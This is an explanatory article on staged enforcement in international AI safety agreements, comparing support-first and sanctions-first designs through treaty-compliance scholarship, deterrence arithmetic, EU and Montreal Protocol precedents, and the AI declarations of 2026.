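# Staged enforcement in international AI safety agreements: when to move from support to sanctions

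## What a staged agreement is, and what exists for AI today

In an international agreement on AI safety, governments promise one another to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, for instance by testing systems before release or reporting serious accidents. Any such agreement needs a rule for parties that do not keep their promises. One such rule is staged enforcement, under which a party that falls short first gets help to comply and faces penalties only if a later review finds that it still has not done so. Some environmental treaties have used similar rules for decades. No binding international agreement, staged or otherwise, appears to exist for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) as of early December 2026, although governments signed two declarations on the subject that autumn.

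### The parts of a staged agreement

Suppose a treaty requires each party to set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. A mid-sized state joins with no such body, few people who could staff one, and no law letting officials examine a company's model. For three years, the other parties pay part of the institute's costs, train its testers and lend it their software. This is the support phase, the period in which a party that falls short gets money, training or advice and faces no sanctions.

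At the end of the third year, reviewers visit and find an office and a director, but no testers and still no law. Under this treaty, their finding is the trigger, which moves a party from the support phase to the enforcement phase, where a finding of breach can lead to sanctions. The state loses nothing yet. The parties first use the treaty's non-compliance procedure, its process for handling a failure without going to court, to decide whether the shortfall amounts to a breach. If it does, they turn to a sanctions ladder, a set of penalties applied in steps from mild to severe. The first step is perhaps a public warning, followed by the loss of voting rights and then the loss of access to advanced chips.

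The drafters could have chosen another trigger. A fixed date would move every party to the next stage at the same time, regardless of its record. An event, such as a serious accident with an AI system, could move one party years before the others.

Australia and Canada have an agreement similar to the support half of the example. According to the Australian Department of Industry, their AI safety institutes would exchange evaluation methods and do joint research, and Australia planned to open its institute in the first half of 2026. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which governments normally use when they do not want penalties if the work stalls.

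### Reviewing a party and testing a model

The reviewers in the example carried out a compliance review, which assesses whether a state or firm has met its duties under the agreement. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Drafters can use either as a trigger, but one may find a problem where the other finds none. A state may keep all its promises and run an excellent institute, whose testers then discover that a model built on its territory can help with biological weapons. Its partners will still want action within days. Another state may be plainly in breach because it has no institute, yet endanger hardly anyone because it has no AI industry.

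The choice of trigger affects what the sanctions are for. People normally expect fault to be established before someone is punished, and a compliance review does this. If a model evaluation instead shows that a model is dangerous, an urgent halt may be needed even though no one has broken a rule.

Evaluations are also less reliable evidence than a pass or fail mark suggests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals of the preceding two years and the research behind them. They report that changing the wording of a test can alter a model's score significantly, and that nobody can list in advance all the abilities that might prove dangerous. They cite the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti: a model that fails a test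 for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. A treaty that tied sanctions to such tests alone would therefore sometimes penalise developers of harmless systems. Righetti proposes designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Until such a trial is done, his approach gives developers the benefit of the doubt, whereas two other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, would count uncertainty against developers by requiring them to supply positive evidence of safety.

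Both kinds of assessment depend on verification, in which parties check one another's declarations through methods such as inspections and records of chip use. Someone still has to judge whether the resulting facts amount to a failure.

### Who would come under the rules

States sign treaties, but private firms build nearly all of the AI systems these agreements would cover. A frontier developer is a firm that trains some of the most capable AI systems of its time. There are only a few, mostly in the United States and China; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. A firm's host state is the state with legal authority over the firm or its data centres, and an agreement between governments applies to the firm only through that state.

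The number of firms an agreement covers depends on where its drafters set the threshold. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared, the threshold at which duties begin ranges ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The higher figure is also the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A low threshold would cover many more developers, including some in states that have never supervised one.

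States differ widely in their capacity to supervise AI developers. By early 2025, by the same count, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had a safety institute or something similar, while most of the world's states had neither. The United States has already shown that a host state can hold back its own developers at short notice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials assessed what it could do. In Fortune's account, the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

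Any plan that begins with support faces a difficulty, because the states that most need help host few frontier developers or none, while the United States and China, which host most of them, could easily fund their own institutes. Training and money may greatly help a country that is about to receive its first large data centre, but they are unlikely to change much in those two countries, where any obstacle will be political.

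### What governments have agreed so far

The only treaty in the field is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not catastrophic accidents or loss of control. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, and that only the EU had ratified it by September 2026. Until it enters into force, the general law of treaties requires signatories only to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

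Even in force, the convention would have no sanctions phase. A Conference of the Parties would interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out, but Portfolio notes that it would not be a court or a sanctioning authority. The convention includes a general duty to cooperate and encourages parties to help outside states join, but it provides no fund for either. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, finds that exemptions for the private sector and national security will probably weaken the convention, and also points to China's absence. The exemptions are serious gaps for an AI safety agreement because frontier developers are private firms and governments treat these firms' most capable models as a security matter.

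The declarations of autumn 2026 address frontier AI more directly but have less legal force. On 21 September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 leaders including themselves. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency,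 which inspects nuclear facilities, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

The Call includes a promise of support, but no budget, and outlines a trigger that would rest on model evaluations. The only consequence the signatories set for crossing a threshold is a meeting. The Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list of names. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea of the institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but member states would still have to negotiate all of it.

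Separately, the United States and China announced on 26 September, after a summit in Washington, that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. Such a channel could give early warning of an accident, but neither government has announced a duty to use it, help for a partner that can't, or a penalty for failing to do so.

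Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific safety mechanism. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Such an agreement would be narrower than one on the safety of frontier models in general, and Bessent mentioned no means of checking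 it.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. This matters for the design of sanctions because chip access is one of the few valuable things that parties could withdraw from a state in breach, and the United States already withholds much of it from China for reasons of rivalry. Parties will not influence a state by threatening to take away access it no longer has, but they might by offering to restore it.

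France, meanwhile, had gathered governments and companies behind a declaration of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine government signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The developers among them commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. All signatories commit to a common framework for evaluation, to sharing information about serious incidents, and to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration offers support through technical cooperation and a public store of evaluation results and methods, which would help countries with few testers of their own.

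The declaration has no sanctions clause, and because its standards come from national authorities, any penalty would have to come from national law. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, although Bessent took part in the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made commitments that the United States, their host state, has not. They can quietly drop these commitments, and no other signatory has legal authority over their American operations.

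Leaders can next take this up at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), where Trump and Xi are likely to meet. Expectations for AI safety should be low, because the American hosts have put AI under innovation, with the emphasis on deployment and on keeping differing national rules from slowing business (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). The following year may offer more, since the British government wants to put AI at the front of its 2027 G20 presidency (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

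### Support, sanctions, or both

Trump has said there should be no global regulation of this kind. Those who want an agreement disagree about what should happen to a party that fails to comply. The first position is to offer only support, as the declarations of 2026 do in practice. The argument for this is that it increases participation, because governments and firms will sign a text that cannot hurt them. Supporters also argue that an institute built with outside help is worth more than a duty that a state ignores. Critics doubt that this approach changes behaviour. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris declaration, but that it would never work without enforcement and regulators to follow up. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) responded similarly in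 *Statement* to the September speeches at the UN. He welcomed capacity-building and said that the urgency of the situation demands practical solutions.

Others want enforcement from the first day. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of any model above a compute threshold if the risks were unacceptable. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, would limit training from the outset. In June OpenAI, one of the firms that such treaties would restrain, called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, Gizmodo reported. The argument for immediate enforcement is that developers bring out new models within months, so a three-year support phase could outlast several generations of the systems that the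 treaty is meant to control, and some of the feared harms could not be undone. But immediate sanctions would penalise states that have no means of complying yet, and would give hesitant governments a good reason to stay outside.

A staged agreement offers support first and sanctions later, to attract participants while keeping a means of enforcement. Unlike an agreement that uses only support or only sanctions, it lets a party with no intention of complying take the help, use up the time before sanctions, and then leave or obstruct as they approach. Whether that risk is worth taking depends a good deal on why parties fail to comply. If a government lacks testers and laws, early penalties punish it for being poor or late. But a government that has both may prefer to let its developers run ahead, and each year of support then gives them another year to do so.

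## Finding out why a party fails to comply

Staged enforcement borrows from both sides of a debate that lawyers and political scientists have had since the early 1990s about whether states that break treaties are mostly unable or mostly unwilling to comply. The management school believes that most breaches are honest failures that money, advice and clearer rules can fix. The enforcement school believes that states weigh the gains from cheating against the losses, so only the prospect of a loss makes them keep difficult promises.

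### The case for support

Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the management school's position in *On Compliance*, arguing that states seldom breach treaties deliberately. In their view, governments have too few analysts to keep reassessing whether each treaty still serves their interests. Once a ministry has a rule, it tends to follow it, and an official who proposes an outright breach has a lot of persuading to do. States also help to write the treaties they sign, so they seldom sign ones that plainly hurt them. Chayes and Chayes attribute most of the remaining non-compliance to three other causes.

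A party may fail to comply because the agreement's language is unclear. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences required each country to place certain radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the American silence had encouraged it. Of the many violations alleged against the Soviet Union, Chayes and Chayes regard only Krasnoyarsk as beyond reasonable dispute. The episode fits their argument less well than they suggest, since a state may begin with an honest reading of a vague rule and later exploit it. A duty to adopt "adequate safeguards" for an AI model would leave far more room for such exploitation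 than a rule about where to put a radar.

They also point to a lack of capacity, which matters only for some duties. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is much harder, because the government must change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors, scientific advice and money. Rich states fail at such tasks too. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, both of which had export controls and presumably meant to enforce them. Most duties in an AI safety agreement would resemble cutting emissions, since the state would have to supervise private firms.

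The last cause is time. Changes to an industry or a legal system take years, so a review at any one time may find many parties in breach even though they are on course to comply. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons allowed seven years for the agreed cuts, in three phases.

As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes treat these causes as defences. A party accused of a breach may plead that the rule was unclear, that it lacked the means to comply or that it needed more time, and if the others accept the plea in good faith, there has been no violation. A staged agreement could usefully adopt this idea by requiring a party that wants to stay in the support phase to name its defence and provide evidence for it, which is more demanding than appearing on a list of states in difficulty.

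If most failures are of these kinds, sanctions make little sense. They are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and fining a state that lacks inspectors will not provide them. But the claim about "most failures" rests on judgement. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, and that they assume a tendency to comply because the assumption is useful for improving treaties. They cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to keep it. The number could be so low because states keep their promises readily, or equally because they rarely make inconvenient ones.

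### The reply: most treaties ask for little

The second possibility is the basis of the enforcement school's best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement rare. But they argue that high compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence of how well states would comply with a more demanding one, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break. They think the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

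Whaling is an extreme example. Raustiala (2000) reports in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that the parties to the whaling treaties for many years set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the whale population crashed. Raustiala also describes former Soviet states that met their obligations under several environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less. A treaty on frontier AI could likewise achieve high compliance with little effect if its limits were set just above what developers already planned to do.

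Downs and colleagues find the same shallowness in arms control. The first agreement from the strategic arms talks of the 1970s froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The second required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but allowed total weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The later *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of multilateral environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement provisions. This strong correlation does not establish that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible, because states that care a great deal about a problem may be readier to accept both large cuts and penalties.

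Breaches are better evidence, because they are less affected by states' choice of easy treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time, states could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by about a fifth. Governments that could build such ships had the capacity to comply, and tonnage is a clear measure. In fisheries, the rules of eleven international commissions were weakly enforced and widely broken, and the main offenders were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. In trade, protectionist lobbies at home, rather than a lack of training, explain most of the violations that Downs and colleagues examine.

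Counterexamples include the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and START, which all required deep cuts and provided for hardly any enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts don't show what a lasting Soviet government would have done. This is persuasive for START, but less so for the missile treaty, which Moscow signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement put together, but rightly add that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand.

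Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments changed the rule and required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. The management school credits transparency, because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and the penalty were introduced together, and each probably depended on the other. Detention would have been hard to justify against a ship only suspected of dumping oil at night, and an inspector's report would not have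 worried owners much if their ships could still sail. Drafters of AI rules could look for similar duties that apply to equipment inspectors can see and count.

So the schools disagree more about which promises are typical than about particular states. Downs distinguishes two situations. In the first, each party does best by following the common rule as long as the others do, so enforcement hardly matters. Examples are procedures for emergencies at sea and for notifying others of a nuclear accident. In the second, a prisoners' dilemma, all parties gain if all keep the rule, but each gains more by breaking it while the rest comply.

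An AI agreement would contain some promises that parties have little reason to break and others that they are tempted to break. The incident channel that the United States and China have discussed is closer to the first kind, although a government may still want to hide an embarrassing accident. A limit on training powerful models is a prisoners' dilemma if a developer's state expects an advantage from going further than its rivals. A party's record on the incident channel is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep to the training limit.

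### How much punishment a promise needs

The enforcement school's argument can be put as a calculation. Suppose that states meet the same choice again and again, and that a party caught cheating suffers a penalty for some number of periods afterwards. The party complies if

g ≤ p × L × (d + d² + … + d^T)

where g is the gain from cheating once, p the chance of detection, L the loss in each period of punishment and T the number of periods it lasts. The discount factor, d, measures how much the party cares about the future. At d = 0.9, a loss of 10 next year weighs as much as a loss of 9 today, and a loss the year after weighs 8.1.

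In one example, a party gains 6 by cheating and loses 2 in each period of punishment, with a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection. The losses over four periods have present values of 1.80, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31. They total 6.19, just enough to outweigh the gain, whereas three periods would total only 4.88. If the chance of detection falls to one half, the punishment must last eleven periods, because each added period is further off and counts for less. If the chance is 0.3, even endless punishment produces an expected loss of only 5.4, so the parties would have to improve detection or impose a larger loss per period. At a detection rate of one half, doubling that loss to 4 reduces the required length to four periods again.

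A government that expects to lose office soon may have a much lower discount factor. At d = 0.7, endless punishment with certain detection is worth only 4.67, again less than the gain of 6.

Downs and colleagues work through a fuller version in which two states, each with tariffs of 100 per cent, agree to cut them. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The numbers come from assumed payoffs and do not apply to AI, but the pattern is general. To deter cheating, a penalty must match what the cheat gained, which may be far more than what the victims lost, contrary to a common intuition about fairness.

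The same arithmetic shows a weakness in staged enforcement. Suppose that a party could comply but prefers not to, and that the agreement gives it a support phase of three periods without penalties. It gains 6 by cheating in each of these periods, which is worth 16.26 in present terms. If penalties start only in the fourth period, even an endless loss of 2 per period amounts to just 14.58 in present terms. The party will therefore cheat, although it would have complied under immediate enforcement. Drafters can prevent this by making later penalties heavier (a loss of 3 per period would be enough if it never ended) or by excluding some duties from the support phase. Duties that only require a party to refrain from something are the obvious candidates, since a party needs no training to meet them.

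Support can become part of L. Downs counts withholding a promised loan or technology transfer as a punishment like any other, because it lowers the net benefit of cheating. A party that values the help therefore has something to lose during the support phase, provided the others can stop the help when they discover bad faith.

The calculation fails if cheating can win a decisive lead. It assumes that g is a limited gain, that the other parties can keep imposing L as long as they choose, and that the cheater will still need them in later periods. If a state secretly trains a system that gives it a lasting military or economic advantage, the gain continues for years and may have no sensible upper limit. The other parties may also lose the power to punish, or become afraid to use it.

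Even a modest chance that a cheat's lead will put it permanently beyond punishment greatly weakens deterrence. With certain detection, four periods of punishment were enough. If there is also a 30 per cent chance in each period that the cheat escapes punishment for good, it multiplies each future loss by 0.63 per period instead of 0.9, and its losses from even endless punishment total only 3.4, against a gain of 6. A longer punishment does not help when the cheat expects to be out of reach. The other parties would have to find the violation during the training run and be able to stop it, or make cheating physically difficult. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would put a party beyond punishment, but a government that believed it would would behave as if the formula did not apply.

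### Rewards first, penalties later

Downs and colleagues model only punishment. The closest formal counterpart to a staged agreement is the model in Chen and co-authors' *First Carrot, Then Stick* (2015), in which an institution has a limited budget for rewarding cooperators or penalising defectors. The institution rewards cooperators while they are few and switches to penalising defectors once cooperators' share of the population passes a threshold.

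Rewarding cooperators first and penalizing defectors later saves money because the budget is divided among the smaller group at each stage. Suppose there are 100 players and a budget of 100 units. When ten cooperate, the institution can give each of them 10 units, but the same budget spread over the ninety defectors would impose a penalty of little more than 1 on each. When ninety cooperate, it can impose a penalty of 10 on each remaining defector. If a unit of budget buys as much penalty as reward, the best time to switch is when half the players cooperate.

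Because the switch in this model depends on the state of the whole group, the model supports starting penalties for everyone once enough parties comply. This differs somewhat from the staged agreements discussed so far, which move each party on its own record or on a fixed date. The model also assumes a large population whose members copy the most successful behaviour. A treaty among a few powerful states is very different, and a rule that half the parties must comply could be satisfied without the United States or China.

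*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2021) is closer to the subject. It models a race to develop a technology, in which players either take safety precautions, which slow them down, or skip them and risk a disaster. Penalties can slow unsafe developers, but in some conditions they also hold back innovation that would have been worth its risks. Rewards for safe developers avoid this in several of the scenarios, because they speed those developers up. That is a reason to include benefits for compliance even among rich parties. Both models can help a designer decide when to reward and when to penalise, but not whether a party's excuse is true, because every player in them is able to cooperate.

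### Help and penalties together in the European Union

The European Union has long used both support and sanctions on the same states. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes this system as a ladder, with help at the bottom and fines at the top. EU funds pay for environmental protection and for economic adjustment in poorer regions. New members can negotiate extra time to comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issues guidance where a rule has caused confusion, and for some years it financed exchanges of officials between national administrations.

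When the Commission suspects a breach, often after a complaint from a citizen or firm, it first consults the government informally, which clears up many misunderstandings. It then sends a formal notice, followed by a reasoned opinion with its legal case, and finally refers the matter to the European Court of Justice. The Commission won about 90 per cent of the judgments. Since 1993 it has been able to open a second round of proceedings against a state that ignores a judgment and ask the Court for a daily fine.

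Most cases ended well before that. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent the twelve older member states 15,577 formal notices. Of these, 38 per cent reached a reasoned opinion and 11 per cent went to the Court. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases, and the Court had to impose only one, on Greece, over waste dumping in Crete. Tallberg concludes that help and coercion work best together, and that breaches of EU law are common but seldom last long.

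His figures support the second conclusion better than the first. No group of similar states received only help or only threats, so the combination cannot be compared with either one alone. Fines were also unavailable for much of the period, which means that many governments gave way to publicity and the prospect of losing in court. Most proceedings concerned late or faulty national legislation, which is easier to detect and correct than bad practice. The EU also has an independent prosecutor, a court with compulsory authority and national judges who apply its rulings, which few AI agreements could expect to have.

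In Tallberg's evidence on breaches of EU rules, incentives clearly mattered. The EU's air pollution rules were modelled on German practice, so they cost Germany little, while Spain faced large costs and its authorities refused to implement the rules. Administrative capacity also mattered, but it did not closely match countries' compliance records. In the 1980s the United Kingdom and Ireland had gaps in their administrative staff, which France rarely had, yet over the longer period the Commission opened more cases against France than against either of them. Tallberg therefore treats staffing as a supplementary explanation. Even when a party's administration is weak, reviewers should not assume that this explains its breach.

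Later studies have found cases that fit neither school well. *Law and Order in the European Union*, a statistical study of violations from 1978 to 2002, finds that neither school can explain the differences between countries, and that governments' freedom from their parliaments also matters. Sedelmeier (2009) calls the record of the states that joined in 2004 puzzling, because both schools would have predicted serious trouble. These states had no part in writing the rules, which should have made adjustment difficult, and were thought to have weaker administrations. A designer should be wary of predicting which parties will fail from their wealth or interests alone, and should plan to examine each failure when it happens.

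### A procedure for telling inability from unwillingness

Governments have every reason to describe a choice as a misfortune. Tallberg notes that they tend to blame breaches on factors beyond their control, and he does not accept the description at face value. He counts a breach as a matter of capacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance by its own decision, for instance because a region held the legal power. A government that gave way to a lobby but kept the final say was unwilling, even if it felt that it had no choice. His test can be combined with the distinctions made by Chayes and Chayes and the incentives stressed by Downs into a procedure for an AI safety agreement:

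1. *Record what the party can do when it joins.* Reviewers list its qualified staff, budget, legal powers over developers and large data centres. They will need this later to see whether a shortage is old or has appeared since.
2. *Check that the rule was clear.* An honest party is more likely to have asked for an interpretation before it acted, and to have read the rule the same way when another party's conduct was in question. If the text really is open to two readings, the parties should settle its meaning and judge the state by what it does next.
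3. *Ask whether the duty required action or restraint.* A government cannot plead incapacity if its own laboratory trained a model above the agreed limit. If a private firm did so, the plea may be genuine, and reviewers should find out whether the government knew and what powers it had.
4. *Find out who could have decided otherwise.* A government with a parliamentary majority that never introduced the promised bill was probably unwilling. One whose bill failed in a legislature it does not control has a better excuse. Reviewers should also look for other powers that would have served. The American administration, having already used export controls against Anthropic's models, could hardly claim that it needed a new statute to restrain a developer.
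5. *Compare the failure with the party's other work, and see who gained.* A state that inspects its banks and nuclear plants competently but can't find anyone to inspect a data centre has some explaining to do. Lack of capacity usually causes failures in dull duties as well as valuable ones. If a party files every report on time and fails only where compliance would slow its leading developer, incentives are the likelier cause.
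6. *Offer help that fits the stated obstacle, with a date for results.* If the party says that it has no testers, the others offer to send some. A party that wants to comply will usually let them in and give them work. One that asks for cash instead, or accepts the testers and then denies them access to the models, has given the best evidence reviewers are likely to get.

No single sign proves why a party has failed to comply. A government may refuse foreign testers because it fears espionage, which is a reasonable fear with frontier models, and reviewers could then offer to train its own staff or send an inspector from a state it trusts. Some parties will lack the means to comply and also welcome having an excuse. Finland is an example of how the two can combine. After Finland joined the EU in 1995, the self-governing Åland Islands delayed the country's adoption of EU law, and the Commission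 opened 290 proceedings against Finland in 1996. By 1999, after Finland had found a way to deal with the problem, the number was 44. The obstacle was real, but the government could do something about it. A party that cites such an obstacle should get time to remove it, but the obstacle should no longer count as a justification if the party does not try.

A party can fake inability in several ways. It can leave posts vacant, set salaries too low to attract competent testers, or give the safety institute a duty to inspect without a right of entry. It can hand the relevant power to a regional government or an independent agency and then claim that it cannot act. It can move a sensitive project from a state laboratory to a friendly company, so that it has to supervise the work rather than refrain from it, and failure is easier to excuse. Or it can keep asking for clarification until the support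 phase ends. The record made at accession is the main protection against the first two methods, because it lets reviewers treat a loss of capacity that the government itself caused as a choice. The parties can limit repeated requests for clarification by setting a deadline for questions and requiring new evidence for any second extension.

Reviewers must also consider that a party may only be pretending to comply. Raustiala recounts that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whaling data to appear to be within its quotas. Such a party asks for no help and never enters the support phase, and only verification that does not depend on its own reports will catch it. Once caught, it cannot plausibly blame a lack of administrative skill, because keeping false records for years requires considerable skill.

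The six steps could easily take months, which may be long enough for a party seeking a decisive lead to gain one. The agreement should therefore allow the parties to demand a halt to a dangerous training run before they know why the breach occurred. The halt would deny a stalling state the extra time it wanted. If the state had only lacked inspectors, the other parties could compensate it for the time it lost.

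## Designing the support phase

When reviewers find that a party is willing to comply but lacks the means, someone has to supply those means. Drafters must decide who qualifies for help, what it consists of, who pays, how long it lasts and what a party must do to keep it. The main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to end the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members have run a support fund alongside a non-compliance procedure since the early 1990s.

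### The Montreal Protocol's offer to developing countries

The treaty first covered CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, common in fire extinguishers. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these substances per person each year could put off meeting the limits for ten years. Its one duty in the meantime was to keep its annual consumption from rising above 0.3 kilograms per person.

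The parties later set a stepped schedule for HCFCs, a less harmful replacement for CFCs. Developing countries had to freeze consumption at its 2009–10 average from 2013, then cut it from that level by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. They must end nearly all of it by 2030. A government that does nothing soon misses a step, which gives the other parties grounds to object. With a single ten-year delay, they would have no such grounds for a decade.

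The parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. It pays for factory conversions, training for technicians and customs officers, new laws, and national ozone units (small government offices that run the programme). By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, of which the Fund had approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Many are small. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), a review of that year's work, puts the cost of 286 new projects at $138 million, an average of less than half a million dollars each. Most of the Fund's money, $3.7 billion, has gone to the larger users of the chemicals, while countries that use little have received about $350 million in all.

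Donors share control of the Multilateral Fund with developing countries. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest (IGSD, *Replenishment Report*, 2023). Every three years, all the parties set the budget after an expert panel estimates how much funding developing countries need to comply. By the Fund's own figures, the budget grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26.

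### When a party cannot comply

Developing countries also obtained a legal guarantee. Under Article 5, their ability to meet the limits depends on whether the promised finance and technology arrive. A party that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because the support was inadequate may notify the secretariat in writing. The other parties must consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then nobody may invoke the non-compliance procedure against it. They can also extend this protection. The parties meet once a year, so a well-timed notification protects a government for about twelve months.

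The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted in 1992 and revised in 1998, sets out three ways to begin a non-compliance case. Another party can complain, with supporting evidence. The secretariat can take up a problem it notices while preparing its reports. Or a party can report itself and explain why its best efforts fell short. A party facing a complaint normally has three months to reply. An Implementation Committee of ten elected parties then looks for an amicable solution, and may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. Members involved in a case cannot help draft the recommendations on it. The committee also exchanges information with the executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, so it can check whether a party that blames a lack of funding has received the money. The full meeting of the parties makes the final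 decision.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures that the meeting of the parties can take. The list starts with assistance, such as training, technology and money, followed by formal cautions and then suspension of rights under the treaty, including the rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to draw on the financial mechanism. The parties can therefore use both assistance and penalties in the same case, and they need not establish bad faith before they act.

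Because help is a likely response, a government has some reason to report its own failure. Israel did so in 2025 after exceeding its limit on HCFC consumption in 2024, and the committee noted that Israel was preparing a plan to return to compliance, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. The Ozone Secretariat's index of non-compliance decisions includes rich countries such as France and Greece, as well as Fiji and Micronesia.

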